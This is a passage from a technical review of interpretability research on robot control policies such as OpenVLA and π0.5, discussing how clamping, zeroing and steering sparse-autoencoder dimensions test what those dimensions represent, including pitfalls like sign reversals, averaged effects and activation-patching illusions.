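Ahmed and colleagues clamped dimensions for 14 motion concepts while OpenVLA attempted tasks left out when fitting the SAE. The concepts cover seven different motions, some of them in more than one task suite. For each, they measured the share of steps on which the policy chose an action in the named direction, averaged over six to eight starting states. These are seven of the results:

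| Suite and motion | No clamp | Dimension clamped | Other dimensions clamped | Random direction | Arm displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14 cm |
| Spatial, −y | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 5 cm |
| Object, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 22 cm |
| Goal, +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 20 cm |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 | – |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 10 cm |
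| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 10 cm |

The last column shows how far the arm ended up from its unclamped position along the named axis after 20 steps. For 12 of the 14 concepts, clamping one dimension raised the share from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00, while neither control raised it by more than 0.08. The two exceptions are the downward movements in the table. For each, adding up the directions of all dimensions with that name raised the share to 1.00, so several dimensions seem to represent the concept together.

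Ahmed and colleagues also used regression to fit a direction to each concept's labels. On the 12 successful concepts, these directions reached 0.95–1.00, about the same as the single dimension. So the SAE, which was fitted without labels, found directions that steer about as well as supervised ones.

These results are strong evidence that OpenVLA's later layers can turn these activations into the named movements. They are weaker evidence of how much the dimensions contribute to ordinary movements, because the clamp holds each activation above any value seen during fitting, and a dimension can be named for a movement with a recall of only 5%. When recall is that low, other parts of the vector may account for most of the movements. Zeroing the same dimensions would test how much they contribute. None of the 14 concepts involves the gripper, although MIND's explanations of failure include a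 decision to close it.

### When the arm moves the wrong way

The same test gave the opposite result on π0.5. Clamping the dimension named for movement in the +x direction lowered the share of steps with that movement from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping random dimensions gave a share of 0.48, so the drop was not a general effect of clamping.

The nine named dimensions that Ahmed and colleagues examined were accurately named, with precisions of 0.906 to 0.990. To see why the clamp failed, they calculated the gradient of the action, which is the direction in which a small change to the vector increases the movement fastest. All nine dimensions pointed slightly against the gradient for their own concept, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. Linear probes trained on the correct labels did too, so the SAE did not create the problem.

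A number inside a policy can predict a movement in one direction even though raising that number pushes the movement in the opposite direction. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, p and q. Both are 1 before a movement in the +x direction and −1 before a movement in the −x direction, and the rest of the policy computes the movement as 2p − q. Either number predicts the direction perfectly. But if q rises to 3 while p stays at 1, the movement changes from 1 to −1.

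The way π0.5 refines a movement over several steps could produce something similar. Its action expert receives a partly finished movement and outputs a correction. A dimension that represents how far the movement already goes in the +x direction would predict the final result, but raising it might make the correction smaller. This would fit the reversal, though Ahmed and colleagues attribute it only to how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

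The dimensions that push the arm toward +x would be hard to find by looking at which action each one matches best. Of the 20 dimensions most aligned with the gradient, 14 matched −x best, with precisions of only 0.04 to 0.37. Clamping one of them raised the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 1.00, compared with 0.22 for random dimensions, and no attempt at the task succeeded.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that a dimension's name in π0.5 still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts, since clamping the dimension moves the arm along the named axis. But a name based on precision describes what the dimension's activation predicts. Someone who tried to correct the robot by turning up the dimension named for the desired movement would make that movement rarer.

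### How much success depends on one dimension

Jin and colleagues measured success instead of the direction of movement. They zeroed one dimension at a time and compared dimensions chosen by the event-aligned ranking, which looks for changes in activation around recurring movements, with dimensions chosen by average activation or at random. This table shows the average fall in success in percentage points, with ranges across four layers for each part of π0.5:

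| Ranking | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-aligned | 19.2 | 0.7–2.7 | 81.2–96.4 |
| Average activation near events | 4.2 | 0.0–2.2 | 96.2–96.4 |
| Average activation over the task | 4.5 | 0.2–2.8 | 96.2–96.4 |
| Random active dimensions | None | 0.3–1.0 | 0.7–23.4 |

On OpenVLA, the event-aligned dimensions clearly matter most, and the top three of these account for nearly all of the fall. The size of the edit is unlikely to explain this. The other two rankings select the dimensions with the highest average activation, so zeroing those should usually remove more from the vector.

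The contents of π0.5's backbone can matter even though the effects there are small. When Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 random active dimensions together at the first layer, success fell by 15.5 to 89.8 points, depending on the suite. The same test at layer 16 had almost no effect. The action expert takes input from the backbone at every layer, so a late change affects fewer of those inputs. Zeroing one dimension can also have little effect if others carry the same information.

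In the action expert, by contrast, nearly any highly active dimension is essential. This may partly reflect the size of the change. In the comparison that matched the lengths of the changes, reducing the selected SAE dimension at the last layer to 60% of its activation lowered success from 99% to 77%. Equally large changes in other directions also lowered success, to 79.5% along a principal component (a direction in which the vectors vary a lot), 83% along a raw coordinate and 89% along a random direction.

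None of these milder edits, including the one to the SAE dimension, had a measurable effect on OpenVLA. Edits to other directions might therefore still reproduce the 19.2-point fall if they were as large as full zeroing.

### Why a fall in success does not confirm a name

A robot can fail because it never closes its gripper, reaches for the wrong object or shakes until time runs out, and each of these failures lowers the success rate by the same amount. If zeroing a dimension named "releasing the bowl" makes the robot fail, the dimension matters to the policy, but it might stabilise the arm rather than control the release. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, zeroing an event-aligned dimension in π0.5 made the arm unstable until the attempt timed out.

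Jin and colleagues also tested whether a dimension selected for an event in one task is specific to that task. Zeroing such dimensions in OpenVLA lowered success by 17.8 points on the task they came from and 17.3 points on another. In π0.5's action expert, reducing such dimensions to 70% of their activation lowered success by 24.0 points on the original task and 26.9 points on another. They suggest that many of these dimensions contribute to movements the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

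Measuring the named quantity is more informative. Jin and colleagues scaled dimensions in π0.5's action expert and recorded how high the robot lifted a bowl. In an initial screen of six dimensions on each of two tasks, multiplying one dimension by 1.5 raised the average lift by 6.1 cm on the first task, and multiplying another by 1.5 raised it by 7.2 cm on the second. Every attempt at that setting still succeeded. The dimension behind the 6.1 cm increase came from a random sample, and event-aligned scores and average activation had not picked it out.

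In a separate experiment, they scaled dimension 21, which they had selected by its event-aligned score, from 30 starting states that they had not used before:

| Scaling factor | Change in maximum lift (95% confidence interval) | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm (−14.5 to −13.7) | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm (−0.9 to 0.0) | 29 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm (0.4 to 1.5) | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm (0.1 to 1.1) | 30 of 30 |

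Zeroing the dimension has by far the largest effect, but this is hard to interpret because any change that stops the robot from picking up the bowl will reduce the lift. The small increase in lift when the dimension is multiplied by 1.5 is better evidence of what the dimension represents, since the robot still completes the task and only the height changes. The lift was also 2.2 cm higher than when Jin and colleagues amplified a random dimension by the same factor.

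On a task with a milk carton, amplifying a second dimension, number 628, increased the lift compared with no intervention, but not compared with amplifying a random dimension. Without that control, 628 would have looked like a lifting dimension too.

Even dimension 21 does not seem to make the policy start a lift. When Jin and colleagues gave the policy an unrelated instruction, amplifying the dimension raised the bowl no higher than it rose without intervention. The dimension may only adjust a lift that the policy is already making.

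Recognisable changes in behaviour when a dimension is steered can also support its name. Swann and colleagues added a multiple of a dimension's direction to π0.5's vectors from the tenth step onwards. When they steered with the dimension for alignment before a grasp, the robot moved above the object and hovered there. When they used the dimension for carrying an object, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal. These examples are striking, but they tested only three tasks for each dimension and acknowledge that steering is imperfect.

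When the goal is always in the same place, the carrying dimension could still mean either "go to the basket" or "go to where the basket stood during training". Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, argue that steering one dimension cannot separate an object from its usual location. They instead recorded whole vectors from π0.5 during one task and inserted them during another. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed a different scene. In a related test on a physical robot, they moved the object 10–15 cm after recording, and the arm still went to the old position. This suggests researchers should move the basket before deciding what the carrying dimension means.

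### Dimensions with a function instead of a fixed effect

So far, each name has implied one effect, such as a movement in the +x direction. But a dimension can also support an operation whose result depends on the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls dimensions "value-like" if they carry fixed information, such as the country a city is in, and "pointer-like" if they support an operation, such as copying a word from the prompt. Copying "apple" and copying "car" are the same operation, but they raise the probabilities of different words.

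In the language model Gemma-2-2B, removing nine pointer-like dimensions together lowered accuracy on one word-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active dimensions left it at 93.6% on average. However, removing pointer-like dimensions one at a time in different contexts changed the output scores in a consistent direction for only 3 of 239. The same was true for only 25 of the 10,632 value-like dimensions with enough data. Many of the others had effects that varied within a low-dimensional space.

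A dimension for "following R2" in the sorting game would be pointer-like. Changing the policy's rule from R1 to R2 sends every shape to a different bucket, so every bucket gains one shape and loses one. If the four shapes are equally common, each bucket's probability changes by zero on average, even if the dimension controls every move. A researcher who averaged over the shapes would conclude that the dimension has no effect.

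### Averages that hide opposite effects

Averages can also make an inconsistent effect look general. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two cases. In one, an SAE dimension seemed important for completing sentences that mention two people, but it was active only when the names appeared in one of the two possible orders. In the other, a steering direction had a smooth average effect on questions about gun rights but pushed a significant fraction of the examples the wrong way.

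For each of 12 tasks, Jin and colleagues selected one dimension in π0.5's action expert and zeroed it throughout each attempt, starting from states where the policy normally succeeds. The success rate stayed at 100% on two tasks and fell to zero on the other ten, so the average of 16.7% is not close to the rate on any task.

The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average. A high variance shows that something differs between examples, but not what. Choosing groups such as shapes or tasks in advance is safer than searching for them afterwards.

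### Interventions that open an unused pathway

An intervention can change the output in exactly the predicted way and still fail to show how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with activation patching, which runs a network on input B but replaces part of its vector with the corresponding part from input A. For a direction v of length one, the new vector is:

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) · v

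In the three-value network, let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. If A has x = 5 and B has x = 1, patching A's component along v into B changes B's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if B's input had been 5, so the network appears to carry x along v.

The network carries x through h₃, which the patch did not touch. The direction v combines h₁, which tracks x but does not affect the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but is always zero on real inputs. When h₁ differs between the two inputs, patching along v makes h₂ nonzero.

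Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. They searched one layer's internal values for the direction with the strongest effect on that choice. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. But patching the whole layer made the preference slightly stronger, which is odd if the layer normally carries this information. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the network, patching along what remained removed only 13.5% of the preference.

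A direction in the main vector that passes from layer to layer did much better on the same check. Its effect was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. Values above 100% mean that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

SAE dimensions should be less prone to this illusion, because they are fitted to reconstruct activations accurately, not to have a large effect on the output. In the three-value network, h₂ is always zero, so including it would not improve an SAE's reconstruction. But clamping a dimension at 1.5 times its maximum can still push a policy into states it never normally reaches. Repeating the test at ordinary activations would show whether the effect depends on such states.

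### A test for the sorting agent

Tan and colleagues analysed vectors saved from the sorting agent without changing them while it played. Their circle-to-bucket-1 dimension could help to produce that action, represent a belief that R2 is in force, or simply accompany the move. A clamp could separate these possibilities if the researcher applied it after the game had revealed R1, when the policy should no longer make R2 moves:

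1. Give the policy a history in which it put a triangle into bucket 2 and the game rejected it, then put the triangle into bucket 3 and the game accepted it. This reveals R1 without showing where any other shape goes.
2. Write the coordinates of a circle on the current board into the input, so that the policy only has to choose a bucket. Record the probabilities of all four buckets.
3. Clamp the dimension at the bucket marker and record the probabilities again.
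4. Repeat this with a star and a square on the same board. To test triangles, use histories in which a different shape revealed R1, so that the policy cannot copy its earlier answer.

The hypotheses predict these choices under the clamp:

| Chosen shape | Bucket without the clamp | Action | Belief in R2 | Mere correlate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Square | 2 | 1, or 2 if the effect requires a circle | 0 | 2 |
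| Triangle | 3 | 1, or 3 if the effect requires a circle | 2 | 3 |

Circles can show whether the dimension affects the choice of bucket, but the action and rule hypotheses both predict that circles will move to bucket 1. Stars separate the two hypotheses best, because a push towards bucket 1 leaves them where they are, while a policy that believes R2 moves them to bucket 3. Counting rejected moves would not be enough, since moves of circles would be rejected under either hypothesis.

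If all four shapes switch to their R2 buckets, the reason might be that raising the dimension makes the policy act as if it had received no feedback yet. The policy seems to use R2 by default, and this dimension is active at the start of episodes. To distinguish a lack of feedback from a belief in R2, the researcher could check whether the dimension is also active later in R2 episodes, for every shape.

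The test also needs a dimension from a layer before the last, which may mean fitting another SAE there and finding the corresponding dimension. At the last layer, only the final calculation of the scores remains, so the policy could no longer combine a belief about the rule with the chosen shape. Adding the same direction there changes the bucket scores in much the same way whatever the shape.

The researcher should start with activations that the dimension reaches naturally, then increase them, comparing each effect with that of a random vector of the same length. A positive control would help to interpret a lack of change, such as adding the difference between the average vector after the game reveals R2 and the average after it reveals R1. If that switches the moves but the clamp does not, the dimension is probably only a correlate. If neither has an effect, the test may be using the wrong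 layer or too small a change.

Zeroing the dimension would then test whether the policy relies on it in normal play. When the policy opens with a circle, zeroing the dimension should make bucket 1 less likely if the dimension helps produce that move. If the probability doesn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the bucket groups contain several dimensions and the others could produce the same move. The researcher could check this by zeroing the whole group.
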